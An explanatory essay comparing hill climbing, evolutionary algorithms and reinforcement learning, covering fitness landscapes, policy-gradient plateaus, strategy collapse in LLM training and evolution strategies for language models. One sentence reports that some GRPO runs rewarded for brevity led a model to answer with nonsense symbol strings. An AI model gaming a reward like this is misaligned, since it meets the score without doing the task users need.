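A process that only climbs stops at the first peak it reaches, even if a higher one is nearby. This can happen only if variation is local, so that every new variant is a small change to an existing one. Suppose nearly everyone in a population has fitness 1, but one member in a million already carries a very different genome with fitness 1.5. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of the rare genome to the common one grows exponentially at a rate of 0.5, so the two are equally common after about 28 units of time. The population reaches the higher fitness without passing through the genomes in between, however unfit they are.

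For the same reason, a policy with a separate probability for every action has no false peaks. Shifting probability from any action to a better one always raises its average reward. Learners and populations get stuck when they can reach a better variant only through worse ones, or when the better variant is so rare that they hardly ever try it.

### Two peaks

Let the reward at position $x$ be

$$f(x)=e^{-x^2/2}+1.5\,e^{-(x-4)^2/2}$$

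This landscape has two bell-shaped peaks of width 1, four units apart, with heights of about 1 and 1.5. Between them the reward falls to 0.33. A hill climber on the lower peak rejects every change that lowers the reward, and the nearest acceptable position across the valley is at $x=3.09$. If its mutations have a standard deviation of 0.1, it will practically never get there. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about one mutation in three billion goes far enough, and with a standard deviation of 1, about one in a thousand does. In a network with thousands of parameters, though, large mutations are almost always harmful, so the climber can't rely on them to cross the valley.

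Another kind of search moves a centre $\theta$ in the direction that increases the average reward of noisy copies around it. Averaging over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ widens each peak from 1 to $\sqrt{1+s^2}$ and lowers it. At $s=0.5$ the averaged landscape still has two peaks, so a search that starts on the lower one stays there. The lower peak disappears at about $s=1.3$, and at $s=1.8$ the search can climb from $x=0$ to about 3.4, where the true reward is 1.25. It stops there because the lower peak still shifts the maximum of the averaged landscape towards it. Reducing the noise then lets the search reach the top of the higher peak.

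Averaging favours broad peaks, whether or not they are the highest. If the higher peak had a width of only 0.2, noise of 1.8 would flatten it so much that the search would leave it and settle near the lower one.

### Interacting genes

The best-known model of ruggedness is the NK landscape, which Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the late 1980s. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) defines it for a genome of $N$ genes, each in one of two versions. Each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own version and on the versions of $K$ other genes, and total fitness is the sum of the contributions.

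If $K=0$, one version of each gene is better regardless of the other genes, so there is one peak and any climb reaches it in at most $N$ steps. If $K=N-1$, changing one gene changes every gene's contribution to fitness. When these contributions are random, neighbouring genomes have unrelated fitness, and each genome has a $1/(N+1)$ chance of being a peak, meaning it is fitter than all $N$ of its neighbours. With 20 genes, about 50,000 of the million possible genomes are peaks, and a typical climb ends after a few steps.

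The smallest possible valley involves two genes, with mutations A and B that each lower fitness alone but raise it together. Every landscape with more than one peak contains such a pair, but a landscape with such a pair may still have only one peak, because a third gene can provide a path around the valley. In Kaznatcheev's example, a population acquires mutation C, adds A and B without losing fitness, and then drops C. *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions* points out that biologists can therefore mistake one long ridge for two peaks if they examine too few genes. Some apparent peaks also come from very small samples. The two-peaked landscape that Kaznatcheev shows for a malaria parasite gene covers only four mutations.

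Having more genes doesn't guarantee a path that avoids losing fitness. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (Chen and Tang, 2025) studies very large random landscapes in which each gene interacts with a fixed fraction of the others. These landscapes have exponentially many nearly optimal genomes that are as different from one another as random genomes are. Close to the maximum, no path of small changes connects them without a loss of fitness. At any given level below the maximum, however, such a path usually exists if the fraction is small enough.

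### How populations cross valleys

When Sewall Wright introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, he wrote that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak". He was puzzled by how a species gets from there to a higher peak.

A small population can cross a valley by genetic drift, which is random change in how common a variant is. A harmful mutation occasionally spreads to every member by luck, and a second mutation then completes the crossing. In a large population this hardly ever happens, but a few carriers of the harmful mutation are always present, and one of their offspring may acquire the second mutation before the lineage dies out. Suppose each mutation costs 1% of fitness alone, the two together add 5%, and each arises once in a million births. Standard formulas from population genetics then give these waiting times:

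| Population size | Usual route | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The first mutation spreads to everyone by drift | 2 million |
| 1,000 | The second mutation arises in a rare carrier of the first | 50 million |
| 1,000,000 | The second mutation arises in a rare carrier of the first | 50,000 |

The medium-sized population takes longest to cross the valley because it is too large to cross by drift and too small to have many carriers. Making the valley three times as deep triples the crossing time in the largest population but multiplies it by more than 20 in the smallest. Learners that sometimes accept harmful changes behave like small populations. For a learner using the Metropolis rule from the previous section on the two-peak landscape, doubling $\beta$ from 10 to 20 makes the crossing take several hundred times as long.

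Learning during an organism's lifetime can also help a population cross a fitness valley. *Information Theory, Developmental Psychology, and the Baldwin Effect* (Chastain, 2018) models young organisms that adjust their behaviour towards the nearest good solution. A mutant in the valley then does as well as its parents, so the mutation is neutral instead of harmful. In the model, the time to cross doesn't depend on the valley's depth, whereas without this kind of learning it grows exponentially with depth.

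Some neutral routes exist without any learning. *Experimental exploration of a ribozyme neutral network* examined paths of function-preserving mutations between two versions of a ribozyme (an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction). The landscape there was smoother than in the region the researchers' evolutionary search had sampled. Biologists can also relax selection in the laboratory. *Have you tried turning it off and on again?* proposes alternating strong and weak selection, because constant selection tends to hold a population on the nearest peak. Raising and then lowering the noise in the two-peak search works on the same principle.

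Wright proposed that a species could escape a local peak if it were divided into small, partly isolated groups, because one group could drift across a valley and then spread its genes to the rest. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) reviews simulations that show a similar benefit in teams of problem solvers. Each member of a team climbs an NK landscape and copies better solutions from its contacts. Well-connected teams do best on simple problems. On rugged landscapes, teams with fewer connections find better solutions because their members don't all copy the same early success, but they take longer to agree.

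### Endless climbs without valleys

Wright assumed that a population reaches the nearest peak quickly. Kaznatcheev showed that reaching it can be slow even on a landscape with a single peak and no pair of mutations like A and B. From any genome on such a landscape, there is a route to the peak that improves fitness at every step and changes each gene at most once, but selection may not take it.

*Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a construction from Kaznatcheev's 2019 paper. If the fittest available mutant always takes over, adding two genes to the landscape turns a climb of $k$ steps into one of $2(k+1)$. The climb takes 2 steps with two genes, 6 with four, and about two billion with 60, although the direct route with 60 genes takes at most 60 steps. The fittest next step keeps leading the population away from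 that shorter route. Choosing an improving mutation at random doesn't always help, since on other single-peaked landscapes such a climb almost always takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the cube root of the number of genes.

On some NK landscapes with $K=2$, every uphill route from certain genomes is exponentially long. Most computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no fast method can find a local peak in every problem of a certain large class. Kaznatcheev also proves that if they are right, no process, with or without sex, drift or large mutations, can quickly find even a local peak on all NK landscapes with $K=2$.

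A population in such a maze always has an improvement available, so it is not stuck in the usual sense. *E. coli* populations in a constant laboratory environment were still becoming fitter after 50,000 generations, as one would expect on a hard landscape. But Kaznatcheev acknowledges that they might instead have been crossing a series of small valleys. His proofs concern the worst possible landscapes, and it remains unclear how common those are in nature.

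### Local peaks for restricted policies

In reinforcement learning, a true local peak can arise when a policy is too inflexible. Suppose a robot chooses a position on the two-peak landscape by adding Gaussian noise to a number $\theta$, and it can learn only $\theta$. Its expected reward is exactly the averaged landscape described earlier. With noise of 0.5, the robot gets stuck on the lower peak because it would have to spend a long time acting in the valley to move its policy to the higher one. A population of similar genomes gets stuck for the same reason.

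A softmax policy with a separate score for each of several positions could move probability straight from position 0 to position 4. It has no local peak to get stuck on, but it has to try position 4 often enough to learn that this position is better. A large neural network falls between the robot and this softmax policy. It can't change each probability independently, but it has far more directions to move in than the robot and may find a way around a local peak, as the population did with its third gene.

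Even a flexible learner can get stuck if training never visits some of the situations that matter. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with several separate choices. If training leaves one of them out, the gradient for that choice is zero, and the learner can settle permanently on a policy that gets it wrong. Similarly, selection cannot adapt a species to cold if none of its members experience cold.

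### Plateaus

If training covers every situation and each action in each situation has its own score, exact policy gradient ascent always ends at the best policy. Mei and colleagues proved that the gap between the average reward and the best possible reward shrinks at least in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates. For one situation, the gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{c^2t}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. If that probability falls to 0.1%, the formula guarantees a gap below 0.01 only after 100 million updates. If three actions start out equally likely, a related formula guarantees it after 4,500.

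In one example, a policy chooses among three actions that earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy is nearly optimal after 100 updates. When those starting probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to escape. The delay comes from the extra factor $p_a$ that separates the ordinary policy gradient from the replicator equation, not from sampling noise, because the gradient is exact in both runs.

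Learning can take much longer when a task involves a sequence of actions. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) presents problems in which softmax policy gradient needs exponentially many updates, or even more, to get reasonably close to the best policy. Like a population on one of Kaznatcheev's single-peaked landscapes, the learner could improve at every step and still not reach the optimum in any realistic time.

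Entropy bonuses shorten the plateau. Mei and colleagues prove that, with a bonus of fixed weight, the policy approaches its final state exponentially fast. Because this holds even with exact gradients, they argue that the bonus helps optimisation as well as exploration. But the final state is no longer the best policy. For rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and a weight of 0.1, the best action ends up with a probability of only 73%. One solution is to train with the bonus, then switch it off.

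Another remedy, for which *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* gives a much better bound on the training time, is a *log barrier*, which penalises probabilities close to zero. With $n$ actions in a single situation, it adds $\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_a\ln p_a$ to the objective. Under the natural policy gradient, this adds

$$\lambda\left(\frac1n-p_a\right)$$

to the rate of change of each probability. That is exactly the mutation term from the mutation-selection equation, with $\lambda$ as the mutation rate.

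Pure selection among single copies of genes has no such plateau. But many organisms carry two copies of each gene, and a recessive variant affects them only if both copies have it. When a helpful recessive variant has a low frequency $p$, the chance that an organism has two copies is proportional to $p^2$, so the variant spreads at a rate proportional to $p^2$. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the probability $p$ of a rare good action also grows at a rate proportional to $p^2$.

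### Early commitment

Real learners estimate rewards from samples, and an unlucky start can keep them from collecting the evidence that would correct their estimates. Suppose one slot machine pays out 60% of the time and another 50%. A gambler tries each once, then always plays the machine with the better average. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the better machine fails on its only trial and the worse one pays. The better machine's average then stays at zero while the worse one's stays above zero, so the gambler never returns to the better machine. Smaldino and colleagues describe models in which groups of such learners are more likely to settle on the better option if they have few connections, because one misleading result doesn't reach everyone at once.

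Policy gradient learners can also commit too early, and the natural policy gradient, which most resembles natural selection, is more vulnerable to this than the ordinary gradient. For example, a learner might choose between two actions that always earn 0.9 and 0.6, with equal starting probabilities, a learning rate of 1 and no baseline. Under a natural policy gradient estimated from samples, every choice raises the chosen action's score by at least its reward, and the learner has about a 29% chance of choosing the worse action on every trial, forever. Under the ordinary gradient, updates shrink as an action becomes more probable, which protects the learner from getting stuck this way. Its chance of choosing only the worse action is about 9% over the first 10 trials and 1% over the first 100, and it tends to zero.

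Subtracting the policy's true average reward would solve the problem in this example, because the worse action would become less likely each time the learner chose it. But if rewards are random, a few lucky draws can still make a poor action dominate. Mei and colleagues note that starting with equal probabilities works well with exact gradients but is not enough when the gradients are noisy.

Genetic drift is the evolutionary counterpart of a learner's early bad luck. A new mutation that raises fitness by 1% still disappears about 98% of the time, even in a large population, because its first few carriers happen to leave no descendants. Drift is less likely to eliminate a variant that has many copies, just as a learner is less likely to misjudge an action it has tried many times. But selection keeps acting on a variant as long as any carriers survive, whereas a gambler who underestimates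 an option stops trying it and so never corrects the estimate.

### Strategy collapse in language models

A language model in training can lose variety for any of these reasons, and sometimes its accuracy then collapses. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found this in Qwen and Phi models. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose for a while and then dropped abruptly under all five standard training methods they tried, including GRPO with and without a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

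Huang and colleagues explain the collapse as selection among strategies. They define a strategy as a group of answers to a question that training updates tend to reinforce or suppress together, which they measure with the gradient similarity $K$ introduced earlier for hitchhiking traits. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups matched recognisable solution methods. If $\nu$ is the total probability of a strategy, $f$ its fitness and $\eta$ the learning rate, one update changes it by

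$$\Delta\nu=\eta\,\nu f+\text{noise}$$

The average fitness is zero, so this has the form of the replicator equation. A similar equation describes competition between answers within a strategy. Fitness here includes the effects of training on all other questions. A method that gives the right answer but suits few problems can therefore have negative fitness and decline.

One can write any change in probabilities in this form by calling each relative growth rate a fitness. The analysis adds something new only because Huang and colleagues also argue that the quantities behind fitness barely change while the strategies compete. In a long answer, a small change in the parameters affects the probability of every token, and these effects add up, so the answer's probability changes much faster than its gradient similarities do. From this they prove that, under their assumptions, one strategy per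 question very probably ends up with almost all the probability. They also treat advantages as nearly constant, considering only changes due to clipping, and this is the weak point because advantages shrink as the average reward rises. If two strategies both always succeed, neither has an advantage over the other.

According to a second theorem, a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to be accurate on many questions with different answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that concentration must eventually destroy accuracy. This doesn't seem to follow in general, because one reliable method per question would be enough. In the *Echo Chamber* experiments, models switched to using almost only one format, and their accuracy rose most during the switch. Selection alone also can't explain a fall in training reward, because it never lowers the average when rewards are fixed. The fall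 probably also involves noise, steps that are too large, or differences between the training and test questions. Concentration may make a model more vulnerable to these, just as a population with little genetic variety is more vulnerable to a new disease.

The experiments partly support using concentration as a warning sign. Huang and colleagues measure how closely the gradients for a group of answers align, on a scale where unrelated answers score 1 and 16 identical ones score 16. This index rose above the top of its normal range, 1.013, before accuracy collapsed. In the GRPO run they describe, it crossed that threshold early in training, long before its final surge, so the crossing is a poor guide to when accuracy will collapse. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, strategies could become concentrated without accuracy collapsing. Their second theorem doesn't apply there because all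 the questions share the same four answer options.

The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. First, before training, another language model writes four hints for each question, each suggesting a different method, and the model being trained practises with all four. The second part is a penalty based on how much more probable each method's correct answers have become since training began. It holds back the methods that have gained most and favours those that have fallen behind, without opposing improvements that they all share. This resembles negative frequency-dependent selection in biology, in which variants do better when they are rare, and which can preserve several variants indefinitely.

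With Mesh Learning, Qwen3-4B solved 56.7% of the 2026 AIME problems on average, compared with 43.3% for the best standard method. The difference is 16 answers out of 120, from four attempts at each of 30 problems. The lead grew to 32.6 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem, which suggests that the model had kept more of its variety. Gains on larger tests were smaller, about two percentage points on both GPQA and a set of 500 mathematics problems. Training with GRPO and the hints but without the penalty left the AIME score at 43.3%, so access to several methods was not enough to improve it.

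## How do hill climbing and evolutionary algorithms compare with reinforcement learning in practice?

A hill climber makes poor use of its trials. It checks only whether each new parameter vector scores at least as well as the old one, and it discards any that scores worse, even slightly. The evolutionary algorithms that engineers use instead usually test many variants and use the differences between their scores.

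### The main algorithms

*Evolution strategies* began in the 1960s with the engineer Ingo Rechenberg, whose original version compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better. The version now common for neural networks repeats four steps:

1. Draw $N$ random perturbations $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_N$, each a list with one standard normal number per parameter.
2. Make $N$ copies of the network with parameters $\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i$, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, and measure each copy's reward $R_i$.
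3. Subtract the mean reward and divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with a group of answers, to get scores $Z_i$.
4. Discard the copies and move the original parameters by $\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i Z_i\epsilon_i$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

If copies with a higher value of some parameter tend to earn more, the sum raises that parameter. Apart from scaling, the sum is the covariance of reward and parameter, which is the selection term of the Price equation. It also estimates a gradient, because

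$$\nabla F_\sigma(\theta)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\right]$$

where $F_\sigma(\theta)$ is the average reward of noisy copies of $\theta$, the averaged landscape of the previous section. The method needs only the rewards. It does without backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each parameter affected an output.

Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES), which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed around 2000, also learns what shape the noise should have. It draws each generation from a normal distribution with mean $m$, step size $\sigma$ and covariance matrix $C$, ranks the samples, and moves $m$ to a weighted average of the better half. It then adjusts $C$ so that the distribution widens along directions that have recently helped and narrows along the others. To set $\sigma$, it keeps a running sum of the moves of $m$ in which older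 moves count less. $\sigma$ grows when this sum is longer than random moves would make it, which happens when the moves keep pointing the same way, and shrinks when the moves cancel out.

This works very well with a few hundred parameters, but $C$ has an entry for every pair of parameters, which comes to about 25 billion billion distinct numbers for a network with 7 billion parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier uses on language models that adjusted only 325 parameters in one case and at most 1,600 in another.

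A *genetic algorithm* keeps a whole population from one generation to the next. It scores the members, picks parents by favoring high scorers, and makes each child by *crossover*, taking some parts from one parent and the rest from the other. It then mutates the children, and it often copies the best parent unchanged into the next generation. Crossover helps when the parts work independently, because a child can inherit a good first half from one parent and a good second half from the other. The parts of a neural network rarely work independently because its units interact.

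Other algorithms keep an archive of different kinds of solutions. The best known, MAP-Elites, sorts solutions into cells by features that the engineer chooses, such as a program's length and complexity, and each cell keeps the best solution found so far with those features. The algorithm picks an occupied cell, mutates its solution, and stores the result in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution. A clumsy but unusual program can therefore survive alongside much better ones, and its descendants may later cross a fitness valley to reach a better solution.

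### Noise in parameters and noise in actions

Under GRPO, a language model explores through its actions, sampling each token from its policy. In the version of evolution strategies that Qiu and colleagues use, each perturbed copy of the model always picks its most probable token, so the only randomness comes from the one-time perturbation of its parameters. In a walking robot, noise in the actions would jerk the joints at random from moment to moment, while noise in the parameters would give the robot a slightly different gait for the whole walk.

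If a 1,000-token answer earns a single reward, a policy gradient adds up 1,000 random terms, so its variance grows with the length of the answer. An evolution strategy perturbs the parameters once per copy of the model, so extra tokens add no noise. However, a policy-gradient method such as GRPO uses backpropagation to calculate how each parameter affects the probability of each sampled token, while an evolution strategy gets only one score per copy and has to use those scores to estimate how to change every parameter.

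Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 theoretical analysis by Anirudh Vemula and colleagues that compares adding noise to parameters with adding noise to actions. The difficulty of the first grows with the square of the number of parameters, whereas the difficulty of the second grows with the square of the number of action dimensions and the fourth power of the task's length. Large language models have so many parameters that this makes perturbing them seem hopeless.

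### Why thirty perturbations can be enough

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, explain why it isn't. On an even slope, a copy's score $Z_i$ is simply the distance $u_i$ that its perturbation goes uphill, in units of $\sigma$. Step 4 multiplies the perturbation by this score, so its uphill part becomes $u_i^2$, which averages 1. The update therefore moves an expected distance $\alpha$ uphill, however many copies there are. In all the other directions it averages $N$ random numbers with mean zero, which leaves a sideways movement of about $\alpha\sqrt{n/N}$ in a network with $n$ parameters. When $N$ is much smaller than $n$, the cosine of the angle between the update and the true gradient is about

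$$\sqrt{N/n}$$

With 30 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, the cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient is 0.000065, which corresponds to an angle of 89.996 degrees. The model moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit uphill. Getting the update within 60 degrees of the gradient would take more than two billion copies.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from such angles that evolution strategies applied directly to large language models are ineffective and unstable. But the angle alone doesn't determine how much an update gains. If the rewards contain no noise and the perturbations are small, the expected gain is roughly

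$$\alpha|g|-\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\operatorname{tr}Q$$

where $|g|$ is the steepness of the slope and $\operatorname{tr}Q$ is the downward curvature added up over all directions. Sideways movement costs reward only where the landscape curves, and a pretrained language model seems to be nearly flat in most directions. More copies help only until the second term is small. When Dailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, the gain per update levelled off at about 30 copies.

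For much of that training, all 30 copies scored worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. A hill climber would have rejected all the copies and stopped. The perturbations all have almost exactly the same length, so they lose roughly the same amount of reward to curvature. Subtracting the mean reward removes this shared loss, and the remaining differences show which directions did less badly. The update is also only about 9% as long as a perturbation in these experiments, so it loses about 1/120 as much reward to curvature. In organisms, by contrast, surviving offspring keep their mutations in full.

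Smaller perturbations produced copies that beat the original, but training was slower. Measured accuracy varies erratically between neighbouring parameter settings, which obscures the effect of a small perturbation. Moving a short distance towards the single best copy also worked, though less well than averaging all 30. Dailey and colleagues call the result a new paradigm of optimisation, but their own equations describe a very noisy estimate of the gradient. It is surprising how much noise a pretrained network tolerates.

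*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) provides a good check on this account. If the updates were purely random steps, the parameters would end up about $\alpha\sqrt{nT/N}$ from their starting point after $T$ updates. For the 4-billion-parameter model trained with evolution strategies, this gives 86.6 after 100 updates and 173.2 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO reached similar accuracy on the tasks after moving the parameters only 1.0 and 1.8. Nearly all the change under evolution strategies was therefore neutral drift, the process Kimura (1968) used to explain most evolutionary change in DNA.

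### From games to language models

In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train deep networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with results comparable to those of reinforcement learning methods of the time. They taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes by spreading the work over 1,440 processor cores. The work was easy to divide because the cores needed to exchange little more than rewards. On Atari, evolution strategies used three to ten times as much data as the reinforcement learning method they were compared with.

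In 2017, Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues showed that a genetic algorithm with mutation but no crossover could train networks with about four million parameters. In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues compared evolution strategies with a method that estimates the gradient at a single point, using a network of about 167,000 parameters. Perturbing the parameters did less damage to the networks trained by evolution strategies, as one would expect, because evolution strategies maximise the average reward of noisy copies of a network and so favour broad peaks.

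In 2025, Qiu and colleagues, mostly at Cognizant AI Lab, extended evolution strategies to models with billions of parameters. They trained seven Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on Countdown puzzles, using 30 copies per update and the same settings throughout. With the same number of training evaluations for each method, accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points with evolution strategies, 21.4 with GRPO, and 17.9 with PPO, an older policy gradient method. In another test, which rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for brevity, the model learned to answer with short strings of nonsense symbols in some GRPO runs but in none of the evolution strategies runs.

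Graphics processors (GPUs) run one network on many inputs much more efficiently than they run many different networks, which is an obstacle for evolution strategies. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with EGGROLL, a method that builds the random change to each layer by multiplying two thin random matrices, often a single column and a single row. In that case, a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The altered copies of the network can then share the main computation and each add a small correction, which made training with large populations about a hundred times faster. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that at this width and on a constant slope, using single columns and rows adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance.

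Then came a less favourable replication. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu's program for evolution strategies but a different one for GRPO. Across two small models and four tasks, GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. Countdown is the task that most of these studies share, which makes it possible to set their accuracies side by side, in percent:

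| Study | Model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7 1.5B | 35 | 23 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 75.1 | 74.5 |

On the Llama model, the two scores for evolution strategies are nearly equal, while the GRPO scores differ by 23 points. The large lead in the first study is therefore probably due largely to weak GRPO runs, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned GRPO separately for each model. EGGROLL's lead depends partly on the model. RWKV is a recurrent network that needs little memory per answer, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on the same GPU, compared with GRPO's 64. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer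 design, Sarkar and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally.

### One attempt or many

The more consistent difference concerns variety. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, gave both methods the same amount of computation, which allowed 32 copies per update for evolution strategies and eight answers per prompt for GRPO. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on six tasks, and they trained and tested a fourth on harder mathematics. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with 32:

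| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO scored highest with one attempt in every row, and evolution strategies scored highest with 32 attempts. Evolution strategies may have preserved the 7-billion-parameter model's variety only because they hardly changed the model, whose first-attempt score fell slightly. That can't explain the Llama result, where the scores for one attempt and for 32 both rose.

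Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, evolution strategies typically matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and outperformed it by a growing margin as the number of attempts increased. Hayes and colleagues work in the same laboratory as Qiu, and their comparison is less controlled for the largest models because it used reinforcement learning models released by other groups.

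Ba and colleagues trace the advantage to differences between the copies. Suppose one copy solves a problem 20% of the time and another 80%. One answer from each gives an 84% chance of at least one success, compared with 75% for two answers from a single model that succeeds half the time. But users get the updated model, not the population, and the proof that the benefit carries over to that model assumes the update preserves it.

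Greedy answering may matter more. When each copy of the model always picks its most probable token, a token that leads by 51% to 49% gets the same reward as one that leads by 99% to 1%, so the reward does not directly push the model to become more certain of a choice that already leads. Under GRPO, by contrast, a right answer keeps gaining probability as long as the model sometimes gets the problem wrong.

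### Do evolution strategies damage other abilities?

A network that moves 15,000 units sideways for every unit uphill might well lose abilities that the reward doesn't measure, and Abdi and colleagues found such losses under evolution strategies. When they trained a Qwen model on Countdown with this method, its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell about 10% from its best level and was still falling long after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, the score rose 2.2 points under evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points under GRPO.

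Ba and colleagues blame overfitting to small training sets. Both of those studies used 200 examples per task. After training on the larger GSM8K set, all three models had a higher average rate of success within 32 attempts on five other tasks under evolution strategies, and a lower one under GRPO. Evolution strategies still moved the parameters more than 40 times as far as GRPO did, and resetting most of the smaller changes to zero left accuracy on the trained task broadly stable. How far parameters move is therefore a poor measure of damage. But success within 32 attempts can stay high while first answers get worse, so these results don't fully counter Abdi's.

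### When random guessing works

Success on these benchmarks may also be weak evidence of the search algorithm's quality. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) perturbed pretrained models at random and found that the share of perturbations that improve a model on a task rises with the model's size. They then tried a method without iterated search, which makes up to 5,000 random perturbations, keeps the best 50, and chooses each answer by a vote among them. With equal training computation, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models with up to 8 billion parameters, although answering a question takes 50 times as much computation.

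Part of the gain came from better answer formatting, as it did for some of the methods used for comparison. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining surrounds a large model with specialist variants, each better at one task and often worse at others, so almost any search will find one. Hill climbing, evolution and policy gradients perform similarly under these conditions because good variants are easy to find. A comparison on tasks where good variants are rare would be more informative.

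### Combining selection with learning

Several methods combine evolutionary search with reinforcement learning. In *Ancestral Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each agent in a population acts and earns a total reward $R$. The program draws the next generation from these agents with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, so reward again corresponds to the logarithm of fitness. Before acting, each new agent adjusts its policy using the record of what its parent did.

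That adjustment uses no rewards, because selection has already weighted the records. If $\beta$ is 1 and two equally common actions earn rewards of 1 and 0, about 73% of the new agents will have a parent that took the better action. When each agent makes its parent's action a little more likely, the population shifts on average towards the better one.

*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) combines evolutionary perturbation with gradient-based training. It perturbs a model's parameters to get several different policies, takes one answer from each, and rewards the answers that agree with the majority. It then uses backpropagation to train the unperturbed model on all the answers, weighted by their advantages, much as GRPO would.

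Ba and colleagues ran evolution strategies first and then GRPO. On the harder mathematics test, this sequence scored 52.3% with one attempt and 79.2% with 32. It kept most of GRPO's gain in accuracy and gave the best result of any method with 32 attempts. But the combination isn't reliably better, since on the Llama model it did worse than GRPO alone on both measures.

### When a language model proposes the mutations

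Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves computer programs instead of network parameters. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic scorer. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a loop in which the system samples earlier programs from a database, has language models modify them, runs the results, and stores the best correct ones. The database uses separate "islands" or MAP-Elites to stop one family of programs from taking over. A language model trained on a large amount of code proposes the mutations, so they are far from random and there is some reason to expect them to help.

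In AlphaEvolve the language model doesn't change, so the search's discoveries are kept only in the programs. Other systems train the model on the problem during the search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applied the fixed-model approach to a problem about how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) builds in basin-hopping, a standard technique that climbs to a local peak, makes a random jump and climbs again. After small manual adjustments, its programs matched or beat established solvers.

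How much the evolutionary part contributes is less clear. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports breaking ten circle-packing records for $28, with one language model call per round and no database of past programs. The system keeps only the best program found so far, so it is closer to a hill climber with unusually well-informed mutations.

*Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking. None of the developers had compared their system with random search on the same budget. The paper also cites experiments in which the ranking of search strategies reversed when the budget changed. Until such comparisons are routine, a record set by one of these systems is evidence for the combination of language model, scorer and search, but only weak evidence for the evolutionary search itself.

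### Which tasks suit which method

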